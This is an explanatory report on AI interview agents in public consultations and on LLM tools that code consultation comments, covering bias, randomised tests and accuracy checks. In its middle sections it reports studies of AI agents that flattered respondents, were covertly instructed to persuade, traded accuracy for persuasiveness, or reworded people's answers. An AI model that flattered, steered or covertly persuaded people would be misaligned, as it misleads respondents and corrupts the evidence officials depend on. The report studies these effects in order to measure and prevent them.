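Rules about who gets a follow-up question are harder to spot. In its 2024 survey on assisted dying, Alberta asked whether the province should create more safeguards. A government document shows that people who agreed got a box to explain why, while people who disagreed went straight to the next question. The campaign group MAiD in Canada and Magennis obtained the document through a freedom of information request and reported it in *CONFIRMED*. More people disagreed (47.2 per cent) than agreed (38.3 per cent), a result CTV News had already reported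 in round figures. The group found that all six questions with a comment box offered it to only one side.

In one of the six, the government asked whether health workers had explained assisted dying clearly and let only the 3.3 per cent who disagreed comment, which is a normal way to find out what went wrong. That justification doesn't apply to the question about safeguards, where both sides had reasons worth hearing. Even an accurate summary of the comments on that question would contain no arguments from the larger group. Instructing an agent "if the respondent wants more safeguards, ask which ones" would have much the same effect, though the agent would seem to be asking an ordinary follow-up question.

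An agent's instructions can favour some people without mentioning either side. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes an interviewer prompted to ask three to five follow-up questions about material that is unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic of the person. In a consultation, an agent with that instruction would spend more of the conversation on angry answers than on calm ones.

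The organiser also decides when the interview stops. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) reports 246 interviews on AI at work, each limited to 16 questions. The designers chose five topics in advance and gave each a priority and an expected share of the questions. A limit like this keeps interviews short, but if a resident raises an unexpected concern, the agent has to divide the remaining questions between that concern and the planned topics.

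### Questions that differ from person to person

Everyone who fills in a printed questionnaire reads the same questions, so a critic can check them for bias. An agent, however, writes many of its questions during the interview. People may therefore be asked different questions, and differences between their answers can come from the questions as well as from their opinions.

Suppose 30 per cent of both supporters and opponents of a plan mention cost if the agent asks about it, and 10 per cent mention it otherwise. If the agent asks 80 per cent of opponents about cost but only 20 per cent of supporters, 26 per cent of opponents will mention it (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10), compared with 14 per cent of supporters. The council would conclude that opponents are nearly twice as likely to worry about cost, although the difference comes only from whom the agent asked.

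Small changes to a prompt can change how an agent conducts an interview. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built an agent to ask clients what they need from new software. When the prompt only told it to act as an interviewer, the agent behaved like an assistant and kept waiting for the client to lead. After the researchers added an instruction to ask about the business, it took the lead but sometimes asked too many questions at once. The final three-sentence prompt told it to ask one question at a time, or two on the same topic. In 33 simulated interviews, the researchers found that the agent made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, also cites evidence that different system prompts can greatly change the questions an interviewer generates.

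Publishing the prompt is necessary but doesn't show what the agent asked. The prompt in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) included the instruction "ask one question at a time", yet 28.7 per cent of the turns in which the voice agent asked something contained a question with several parts. If an agent asks whether a bus route is useful and worth its cost, a "yes" could refer to either. The model can also change. In the study of one-hour interviews, the supplier withdrew the first model between two rounds, so a different model interviewed the second group using the same prompt. An organiser needs to record which model ran each interview and keep the transcripts.

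An automated check of those transcripts can catch obviously leading questions. In *SparkMe* (2026), the questions from each of two AI interviewers averaged more than 2.9 on a three-point scale, and only five questions received the lowest grade. But the grader was also a model, and the researchers had merged the top three of its original five grades. Grading questions individually also can't detect an agent that asks neutral questions about only one side's concerns.

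Defenders of adaptive interviews reply, with good reason, that the same words mean different things to different people. In a 2011 survey in British local government, respondents were enthusiastic about "free schools". The term refers to how a school is set up and governed, but it sounds like a promise about fees, as Effortmark points out. A printed form records the misunderstanding as support. An agent can explain the term or ask what the person thinks it means. It can also clarify vague answers, for example by asking someone who answers "liberal" whether they mean somewhat or very liberal. And it could find out when people are guessing. When Schuman and Presser asked about an obscure trade bill without offering "don't know", about 30 per cent of people gave an opinion despite knowing nothing about it.

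The evidence on whether adaptive follow-ups produce better answers is mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites two studies that found deeper answers and others that reached no firm conclusion about the quality of the questions. An organiser can keep most of the benefit of follow-ups by having the agent first ask the main question word for word, with a definition the organiser wrote in advance, and only then ask questions of its own. The organiser can then calculate percentages from the answers to the fixed question and use the rest of the conversation to learn people's reasons. If the agent later discovers a misunderstanding, it should record the corrected answer next to the original, because only some people will have had the chance to change theirs.

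Asking everyone a few identical follow-up questions also helps. The study of one-hour interviews included four of these for its second group, in addition to the adaptive ones, to separate the effect of tailoring questions from that of asking more of them.

### A randomised split of wordings

Careful drafting can't guarantee a neutral question, but an organiser can measure how much the wording matters by repeating Rugg's experiment. When someone opens the link, the software randomly assigns them to one of two versions of the question before the agent says anything. The two groups will then differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. The software should also record who leaves early, since more people may quit one version than the other.

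The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect:

people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share in favour and d is the difference the organiser wants to detect. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning it would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. For a five-point difference when support is near 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per version.

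| Difference to detect | People per version |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 100 |

An effect as large as Rugg's would show up in a small consultation, but a smaller one might not. Team Mirai's 8,200 interviews covered about fifteen topics, or roughly 550 interviews per topic. If half the people in a typical Mirai consultation were given each version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

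The same method works for any line of the system prompt, as long as the organiser changes one thing at a time. Team Mirai could have the agent ask a random half of respondents about proportional seats, then ask everyone the main question again at the end. If the two halves answered differently, the follow-up had changed people's answers. An organiser can also test two changes at once, such as the opening question and the background text, by randomising each independently. The same 3,140 people are then enough for both tests, although finding out whether one change alters the effect of the other takes about four times as many.

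Respondents have to be assigned to the forms at random. Smith first said that Alberta Next would combine the results of its old and new surveys, but her office later decided to report them separately. Separate reporting was the better choice, but comparing the two sets of results doesn't reveal the effect of the new option, because the government changed the form after public criticism. People who responded later may have come because of that criticism, and would have answered differently from earlier respondents on either form.

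Agents also need a separate test in each language, because a prompt that is neutral in one language may not stay neutral in translation. Silber and colleagues examined a question about whether someone should be allowed to give a speech against religion. In the United States in 1974, asking about "the freedom to speak" instead of just speaking raised support from 65.8 to 71.7 per cent. In recent surveys, the word "freedom" affected answers in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in six other countries.

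### When the versions disagree

Splitting respondents between two wordings measures how much the wording matters, but it can't show which version is right, and it doesn't correct for self-selection. When the results differ, officials should see both, each next to its exact wording, rather than an average, which doesn't answer either question people were asked.

Suppose 1,570 people answer each version of the Diet question. On the original wording, 62 per cent agree that the Diet should shrink. On the first balanced wording, 51 per cent want fewer members, 29 per cent want the same number, 2 per cent want more and 18 per cent have no view yet. Support is 11 points lower on the balanced wording, give or take about 3.4. But among the 82 per cent who expressed a view, 62 per cent want fewer members, the same share as on the original wording. The gap probably comes from people with no view, who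 lean towards yes when the question doesn't let them say they have none. A fair report would state that about half of participants want a smaller Diet and nearly a fifth have no view, and that support rises to 62 per cent when the question leaves out the "no view" option.

If 54 per cent support a proposal under one version of the question or instructions and 46 per cent under the other, the report shouldn't describe a majority either way. If the versions show no clear difference, the report should state the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected, because a consultation with 200 people per version would usually miss a five-point difference.

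When an agent adapts its questions to each person, the reasons people give need separate counts for those it asked about a subject and those it didn't. "Forty people mentioned proportional seats" means little if the agent raised the subject with only some people. Officials can interpret the figure if the report says that 30 of the 60 people the agent asked about proportional seats were worried about losing them, and that 10 of the remaining 500 raised that worry themselves.

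## What the conversation itself does to people's answers

Even with a fair question and a balanced system prompt, a conversation can change an opinion while recording it. People tell a conversational agent more than they write in a comment box, but a woman who spends half an hour defending her bus route may finish more or less certain than she began.

### How well agents interview

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) compared AI and human interviewers in speech and in typed chat. Four doctoral students or recent graduates ran the human interviews. Eight sociology doctoral students then graded the transcripts without knowing which kind of interview each came from. They gave two grades from 1 to 5, where 3 is what an average expert could have achieved in half an hour and 5 is what the best expert could have achieved in that time.

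| Interview | Compared with an expert in typed chat | Compared with an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, typed | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, typed | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so gaps of a few tenths could be due to chance. Speaking instead of typing changed the grades more than replacing the human with software did.

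Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to typed interviews with a person or an agent about times they had needed help with their studies. Interviews in both groups took a median of 28 or 29 minutes, but the agent asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. The agent took 3 seconds to write each question, compared with 39 for a person, and collected 65 per cent more text. Coders rated the answers to human interviewers slightly more specific, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.6. With so few interviews, the human interviewers' true lead could be as large as 0.7 points, or there could be no lead at all. The researchers used a small model on their own hardware, so larger models may well do better.

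Agents compare well with the comment box they would usually replace. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, people interviewed about what gives life meaning wrote 142 per cent more words than people who answered in open text fields. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) found that people interviewed by an agent gave more than twice as many words as people who answered a single "why" question, and 0.6 to 0.8 more reasons on each issue. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 1,800 Americans, one follow-up question made answers about national problems and the economy more specific and better explained. But the added text mostly used the same words as everyone else's answers, so the follow-ups probably produced more detail on common points rather than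 points that nobody else had raised.

Evidence is mixed on whether people are more open with an AI interviewer than with a human. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of those who preferred the AI said it didn't judge them. But in an experiment by Guven and colleagues, five of the 20 people interviewed by an AI skipped questions a total of 22 times, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human skipped any. People may find it less awkward to refuse a machine. That could help a consultation, since a skipped question is better than an invented answer.

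People often think well of these interviews, but many would still prefer another format. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), 571 people in Germany talked to an agent about migration and then filled in a standard survey. Most said the interview captured their views better, but many would choose the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 25 of 66 respondents leaned towards a human interviewer, 13 leaned towards the AI and 28 chose the midpoint.

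The favourable ratings also leave out people who gave up. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to the interviews. They lost about a quarter of them because respondents had to type in a number linking their interview to their survey. Many others quit, mostly people who had to speak instead of type.

Agents and human interviewers make different mistakes. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) reports a small pilot in which coders counted 72 breaches of the interviewing guidelines per AI interview and 64 per interview by a student. The agent praised answers and did not follow up on surprising ones, while the students forgot to restate answers and sometimes suggested answers to respondents. Austin and colleagues found that their agent broke an instruction in about half of its interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. It corrected respondents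 in roughly 6 per cent of interviews and pushed back in 5 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because an automated check flagged some harmless requests for examples.

Some failures are more serious. Guven and colleagues discarded all four interviews from the first day of their experiment because the agent repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages. When Wuttke and colleagues tried a newly released model with the prompt they had already tested, it lost focus and asked far too many questions, so they went back to the older model.

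On this evidence, an agent interviews about as well as a trained student. But even a detailed, relevant answer may differ from the one the person would have given before the conversation.

### Asking for reasons

Austin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a neutral agent changes opinions. In December 2024 they asked 2,243 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. One group answered only these fixed questions, a second also explained its answers in a text box, and a third explained its answers to the agent. They told the agent to avoid leading questions and ask at most three follow-ups. Everyone answered the fixed questions again later in the survey.

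People often change their answers when a survey repeats a question, so the group with no follow-up is the baseline. On immigration, the share who changed their answer was 6 percentage points higher than the baseline after the text box and 13 points higher after the agent. On tariffs, it was 3 points higher after the text box, which could be chance, and 8 points higher after the agent. So almost half of the extra change after the agent on immigration may come simply from having to give reasons.

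After the agent's interview, answers moved towards the ends of the seven-point scales, by an average of about 0.06 points on immigration and 0.05 on tariffs. These shifts are very small, partly because most people didn't change their answers.

Another group talked to the agent before seeing the fixed questions. Its support for letting immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher than in the other groups, but its opinion of tariffs was no different. Giving reasons may not explain the whole shift. The fixed question came with the introduction "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through", which may have encouraged more considered answers. The researchers had also told the agent to find out whether counter-arguments might change people's minds, which can bring those arguments to mind.

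Austin and colleagues draw on a common theory of surveys, in which people answer from whatever considerations come to mind and rarely from a stored opinion. An interview changes which considerations come to mind. For example, someone who has just listed three reasons for a policy will recall them more easily a few minutes later.

Asking people to set out their arguments doesn't always make them more extreme. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, cited by Enríquez and colleagues, people's positions became less extreme when an AI system prompted them to give supporting arguments without adding any information of its own. An organiser therefore can't assume that a neutral interview leaves opinions unchanged, or correct for its effect with a standard adjustment.

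### Supplying arguments

An agent can have a much larger effect if it supplies facts and arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models instructed to argue a given side of one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

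*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in typed conversation than skilled human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

Those figures don't apply directly to an interviewer, because the researchers told the models to persuade. But a helpful interviewer also supplies facts. If a resident asks what closing the high street to cars would do, an agent might offer five facts about cleaner air and none about deliveries. As a rough guide, at 0.3 points each, those facts would move the resident's opinion by about 1.5 points, even if nobody intended to persuade them.

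In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed opinions, which seems reassuring, but open persuasion changed them much more. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a general-purpose chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone). Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

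The secret campaign had so little effect largely because the subject seldom came up. Forty per cent of the people in that group never saw the chatbot mention a basic income, even after the researchers added prompts to the home page encouraging people to discuss the economy. A consultation would not have this limit, because every conversation is about the proposal.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues more closely resembles a consultation with a slanted briefing. They paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media more favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on an even split, a shift of 0.168 moves about 7 people in every 100 from one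 side to the other. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiment measures the effect of the slant but not whether the balanced version also changed opinions.

### Agreeing with the respondent

Models also tend to agree with users and praise what they say, which is called sycophancy. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. Participants considered a chatbot unbiased when it agreed with them and biased when it disagreed, although the researchers had biased the chatbots equally in opposite directions.

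An interviewer can influence people's answers with a few polite words. In the 2024 pilot, Wuttke and colleagues told their agent not to judge whether answers were right or wrong, but it still told a respondent, "Your definition of politics is quite insightful." If an agent praises everyone equally, supporters and opponents may both become more certain of their views while the overall percentage in favour stays the same. Officials would then see a town that is more divided than it was before the interviews.

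Respondents can't easily notice this themselves. The German respondents in the 2026 study rated their interviewer as impartial, but a flattering interviewer would probably get the same rating. Reading transcripts is a better check. An organiser can count how often the agent praises supporters' answers and how often it praises opponents', and can stop it from praising answers even if both sides are praised equally.

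Enríquez and colleagues argue that a good facilitator must sometimes challenge people and present counter-arguments rather than flatter them. That makes sense for a tool that helps people think, but an agent that challenges people also supplies arguments. The Mirai interviewer both collects opinions and challenges them. The respondent of 18 October held firm, but a less confident person might have changed their answer.

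### Paraphrasing and asking for assent

Interviewers often restate an answer to check that they have understood it. In a sample exchange published by Wuttke and colleagues in 2024, a respondent says that democracy is less corrupt in the West than in other countries, "like the recent election in Russia". The agent restates this as a contrast with "less transparent elections elsewhere" and moves on to its next question. The restatement replaces Russia with other countries in general, and corruption with a lack of transparency. If the respondent doesn't object, a later reader may assume that they agreed with the agent's version.

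Asking respondents to confirm how an agent has categorized their answers helps less than it seems to. Barari and colleagues had an agent assign each open-ended answer to a category, such as inflation, and ask the respondent whether that was right. Three human coders later applied the same categories to a sample of 100 answers per question.

| Question | Agent's categories that respondents confirmed | Agent's categories that most coders agreed with |
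|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to respondents' tendency to say yes. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 per cent of the time, while coders chose it for 10 to 40 per cent of answers. The errors were usually small. When people did reject a category, they often picked a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. The coders may be wrong in some cases where they disagreed with respondents, since respondents know what they meant.

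Among the opinion questions, the gap is widest for reasons, which are what a consultation most needs to get right. Telling officials that "95 per cent of participants approved the summary of their interview" therefore shows very little. To test how reliably approval indicates accuracy, the software could occasionally show someone a paraphrase with a deliberate mistake and correct it straight afterwards. Suppose people accept 98 per cent of accurate paraphrases and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If they accept 95 per cent of the agent's normal paraphrases, then (95 − 80) / (98 − 80), or about 83 per cent, of those paraphrases are accurate.

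It would also help to ask "What did I get wrong or leave out?" instead of a question that invites a yes.

### Suggesting words

An agent can also suggest wording to someone who is still looking for it. It might ask "Is it the traffic that worries you?" or offer to tidy up a comment. Accepting the suggestion takes less effort than writing, and effort matters in a long typed interview. In the 2026 German study, typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange.

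In their prompt, Geiecke and Jaravel tell the agent to "never suggest possible answers to a question, not even a broad theme". Agents may follow such a rule better than people do. In the 2024 pilot, the student interviewers committed three-quarters of the breaches that involved steering respondents with suggestions.

Rewording people's messages doesn't necessarily change what they think. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023) in which a model suggested new phrasings to people discussing politics with opponents. The suggestions improved mutual understanding without shifting attitudes on policy. However, the model suggested only changes in wording, and one that suggested reasons could have a different effect.

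In a consultation, the wording also has to be accurate, because the official reads the comment and never meets the person. If a furious resident accepts an agent's calmer version of a complaint, the official will underestimate the resident's anger, even though the resident's opinion hasn't changed. The software should therefore keep the original next to any version the agent helped to write.

### Distortion or a change of mind

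Deliberative democrats, who believe that good collective decisions depend on public reasoning, would object to treating every change in a person's answer as an error. Suppose a man opposes the high-street closure until he learns that the disabled parking bays will stay. His new opinion is better informed, and the council would be foolish to record only the old one.

Enríquez and colleagues say an AI system should inform people's choices without manipulating them, which means not distorting the information they need or pressing them towards a particular conclusion. By that standard, the man with the parking bays changed his mind legitimately. If he had given way after four questions in a row about child asthma, he could fairly complain of being pressed, even if every fact in the questions was true.

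A slanted conversation can have a lasting effect on someone's opinion, so a lasting change doesn't show that the conversation didn't distort their answer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers told the models to persuade, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained a month later.

Participants' initial opinions still matter to officials, even if their considered opinions are better, because residents who never spoke to the agent haven't thought the proposal through in the same way. If support rises from 45 to 60 per cent during the interviews, a council that reports only the 60 may be surprised by the reaction when it closes the road. The 45 per cent is a better guide to how the participants' neighbours will react now, while the 60 per cent suggests how they might react after a good explanation. Austin and colleagues don't think researchers can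 say which of the two opinions is the "true" attitude.

A private interview also lacks much of what deliberative democrats value. Enríquez and colleagues attribute the benefits of deliberation to people engaging with others whose lives and interests differ from their own. A resident alone with an agent hears only the considerations that the model and its briefing supply, so calling the resulting opinion "deliberated" claims too much.

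### Before, after and without the agent

An organiser can measure how much an agent changes people's opinions by asking the main question before and after the interview. A comparison group should answer the same question twice without an interview in between. The software assigns people to the groups at random after they give their first answer.

The comparison group also needs a task between the two questions. If its members write their reasons in an ordinary comment box, the test measures only what the agent adds to the process it would replace. Suppose the results are as follows.

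| Group | In favour before | In favour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with the agent | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Comment box | 50% | 53% | +3 points |

People's answers moved by 8 points when they talked with the agent and by 3 points when they only wrote down their reasons, so the agent's own effect is 5 points. Without the comparison group, the council would have blamed the agent for all 8.

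The report should also give the share of people who changed sides. If 10 per cent of participants move from support to opposition and another 10 per cent move the other way, the totals stay the same although a fifth of participants changed their answer. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, the agent made people more likely to change their answers on tariffs, although interviewing them first did not change the average.

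This test needs fewer people than a comparison of two wordings, because each person's first answer provides a baseline:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s / d²

Here, s is the share of people who switch sides between the two questions, and d is the smallest effect the organiser wants to detect. If 10 per cent switch, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 630 people per group, compared with 1,570 per version for a test of wording. With roughly 550 interviews per topic, Team Mirai could detect an effect of about 8 points if it gave half of those people a comment box instead of an interview.

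Some people who answer the main question before the interview will stick to that answer afterward to seem consistent. A third random group can answer the main question only after the interview. If its answers differ from the final answers of the people who answered twice, the opening question has affected the result.

Dropout can distort this test too, so the organiser should calculate the change only among people who answered both times, and report how many dropped out of each group. The result then describes only people willing to finish an interview, whose opinions may be easier or harder to change than other people's.

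If the agent does move opinions, randomly assigning participants to versions with different instructions can show why. If the 5-point effect disappears when the agent stops answering factual questions, its answers caused the shift, and the council can check whether those answers were accurate and covered both sides. If the effect remains, the organiser should look next at the agent's follow-up questions and praise.

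## Turning comments into themes and counts

Officials usually turn consultation comments into a table of themes with a count for each. They first list the themes and then match every comment to them, a step known as theme mapping. A mistake in the list can leave a concern out of the table, and a mistake in the mapping changes a theme's count.

The most detailed public evidence on how well LLMs do this work comes from two British tools. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built Consult. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that the tool has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and all central departments should get it from 2027 if further testing goes well. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which has analysed about 200,000 responses. The builders evaluated their own tools,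 but published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate many of the numbers.

Some councils are building their own tools for sorting comments. Lambeth, in London, first tried pasting comments into a chatbot, but it left some out and sorted others inconsistently. The council then wrote a program that sends the comments to a model in batches. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* reports that staff like the program but gives no accuracy figures.

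### Drawing up the list

Without AI, staff usually base the list on a sample of comments. The Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

The Consult tool drafts its list of themes from all the replies. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from the UK's technology department, describes the steps in an early version. An LLM adds background to the consultation question, then labels each reply as for or against the proposal. It drafts themes from batches of replies with the same label, merges the duplicates, and uses neutral words to rewrite any theme that takes a side. Finally, it maps every reply to the finished list and gives a reason for each choice.

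Neutral wording makes the list fairer but the counts harder to interpret. If 400 people's comments fall under "effect on shops", some may expect more trade and others less. Officials can separate the two groups only by the for-or-against labels. In an early test, those labels matched a senior policy adviser's on about 85 per cent of replies, about as well as two human labellers did.

CAT goes over the comments several times, in a different random order each time, and drafts a new list on each pass. More model calls then merge the lists. CAT also looks for points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights".

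Policy staff then edit the list and sign it off. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, studied this step during a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Staff saw a short list, a longer list from before Consult's final round of merging, and sample comments for each theme. They split one theme covering every legally protected characteristic into a separate theme for each, because they needed that detail for their decisions. They found the work tiring and no easier with practice, and afterwards thought they should have changed less. Sign-off also lets the team behind a proposal merge two objections into one, although the team can do the same when it writes the list by hand.

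The Department for Transport tested CAT's lists in two ways. In a blind evaluation, human coders identified themes without seeing the AI's output. Across 11 questions, CAT found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75 per cent. Only half of CAT's themes matched one on the human lists, and the evaluation doesn't show whether the rest were trivial, invented, or real points that the coders had missed. In live consultations, staff started from CAT's list, read a random sample of comments and made changes. CAT had supplied 90 per cent of the 480 main themes on their final lists. This second measure favours CAT more, since it doesn't count themes that both CAT and the staff missed.

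### Scoring one comment

Suppose a council sorts comments on its high-street closure into ten themes, and a resident writes, "The air will be cleaner, but where will the disabled bays go, and won't the vans all use Mill Lane?" A reviewer assigns the comment to air quality, disabled parking and traffic on side streets. The model assigns it to air quality and traffic on side streets but misses disabled parking.

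Precision is the share of the model's themes that the reviewer also assigned, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the model found, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.80

Low precision or low recall pulls the F1 score down. Both British teams calculate the score for each comment and then average the scores, so a long comment counts no more than a short one.

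Simple agreement looks better than this. The model and the reviewer each made ten yes-or-no decisions and agreed on nine, mostly because both said no to the seven themes that the resident never mentioned. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewer marked 30 per cent of the themes "yes" and the model marked 20 per cent. By chance, both would mark "yes" 6 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.2) and "no" 56 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so they would agree 62 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.74. Analysts normally calculate it over all the comments at once. In CAT's blind test of theme mapping, raw agreement was 93 per cent and kappa was 0.71. The Department for Transport cites one scale on which that kappa counts as "substantial" agreement and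 a stricter one on which it counts as "moderate".

Both measures compare the model's answer with a human's, and people disagree about which themes fit a reply. In an earlier Consult evaluation, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for 62 per cent of replies, and the F1 score between them was 0.81, so a model can't be expected to score 1 against a single reviewer.

### A different top theme in Scotland

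For the Scottish consultation, six reviewers divided up the replies and corrected Consult's mapping on screen. They left the mapping unchanged for 60 per cent of replies, and the average F1 score was 0.76. Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than the exact counts, and that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking. Their example is Question 2, where no theme moved more than one place.

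However, one of those moves changed which theme ranked first. Consult counted 318 replies for theme A and 277 for theme B, but after the corrections, B led A by 329 to 250.

In the published corrections, reviewers removed theme A from 84 of the 318 replies Consult had assigned to it, leaving 234 correct ones, and added it to 16 that Consult had missed. Precision was therefore 234/318 and recall 234/250.

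| Theme | Consult's count | Removed | Added | Corrected count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Other eight themes | 365 | 46 | 130 | 449 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Consult assigned theme A too often and theme B too rarely. The evaluation identifies the themes only by letter, so A and B may be similar themes that different people would separate differently. Even so, the check changed the answer a minister would have received about the public's main concern. Consult also missed 29 per cent of the mentions of the eight smaller themes, compared with 15 per cent for A and B together.

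Reviewers could also mark a reply as "Other", meaning that it gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Across all the questions, they did this 793 times and Consult did it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded no reason in roughly 240 or more replies where a reviewer saw one. Some of these were reviewers' mistakes, or negative comments that they didn't know where to put. When reviewers looked again, they thought most of the missing reasons had been on Consult's original long list. Those reasons were no longer on the list when mapping began, and Consult then rarely used "Other" for replies that didn't fit.

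Longer replies needed more correction. Replies that reviewers handled in under five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes, while those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and 1.1 changes. This matters for conversational agents because the transcript of a half-hour interview is much longer than a typical comment. The evaluations of Consult and CAT covered written replies, so they don't show how well either tool would map interviews.

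### Correcting a count from a hand-coded sample

If officials know a theme's precision and recall, they can correct its count:

corrected count = model's count × precision / recall

For theme A, this gives 318 × 0.736 / 0.936, or 250. The Scottish reviewers didn't need the formula because they had checked every reply. But DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without checking each response. Officials would then have to estimate the errors from a sample.

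Suppose the council receives 10,000 comments and the model assigns the theme "disabled parking" to 1,000 of them. Staff take a random 200 of those 1,000 and a random 300 of the other 9,000, and code them without seeing the model's answers. They find the theme in 150 of the 200 and 6 of the 300.

estimated count = 1,000 × 150/200 + 9,000 × 6/300 = 750 + 180 = 930

The model's total was nearly right, but only because 250 wrong assignments roughly cancelled out 180 missed ones. Given the size of the samples, the true figure is probably between about 775 and 1,085. Most of this uncertainty comes from the second group, where each comment that staff find represents 30 in the full set. CAT also reports a range around each theme's share, but that range reflects only how the share would vary with a different set of comments, not mapping errors.

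Each theme needs its own correction. In Scotland, theme A's count fell by 21 per cent and theme B's rose by 19 per cent, so a single adjustment for the whole question would have made one of the counts less accurate. A correction from one consultation also may not suit the next, since CAT's blind F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the 11 questions. Officials cannot rely on the model's confidence to identify doubtful cases. The Department for Transport found that this confidence appeared close to certainty for every decision, including those that reviewers rejected.

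### Showing reviewers the AI's answer

The largest evaluation used a 2025 consultation by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions on health and disability benefits. 125 reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 replies. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.816 for agreement between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 for agreement between two reviewers. It concludes that Consult assigns themes at least as well as people do.

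The comparison favours Consult because every reviewer started from its answer. Suppose two reviewers each change a random 20 per cent of replies, and never make the same change. Consult will match each of them on 80 per cent of replies, but they will match each other only where both left Consult's answer alone, which is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). Real reviewers often make the same correction to an obvious mistake, which narrows the gap but does not remove Consult's advantage.

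The two scores also come from different phases. In the first, two reviewers judged each of 17,000 replies. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second phase one reviewer judged each of another 70,738 replies. Clearer themes would probably have helped two human reviewers agree as well.

Consult's score can depend heavily on the phase. The Incubator separately evaluated it on replies collected by a campaign website, using the same two phases. In the first phase, Consult and human reviewers worked from the same themes. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, slightly worse than the 0.48 or so they scored against each other, though the difference could be due to chance. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86.

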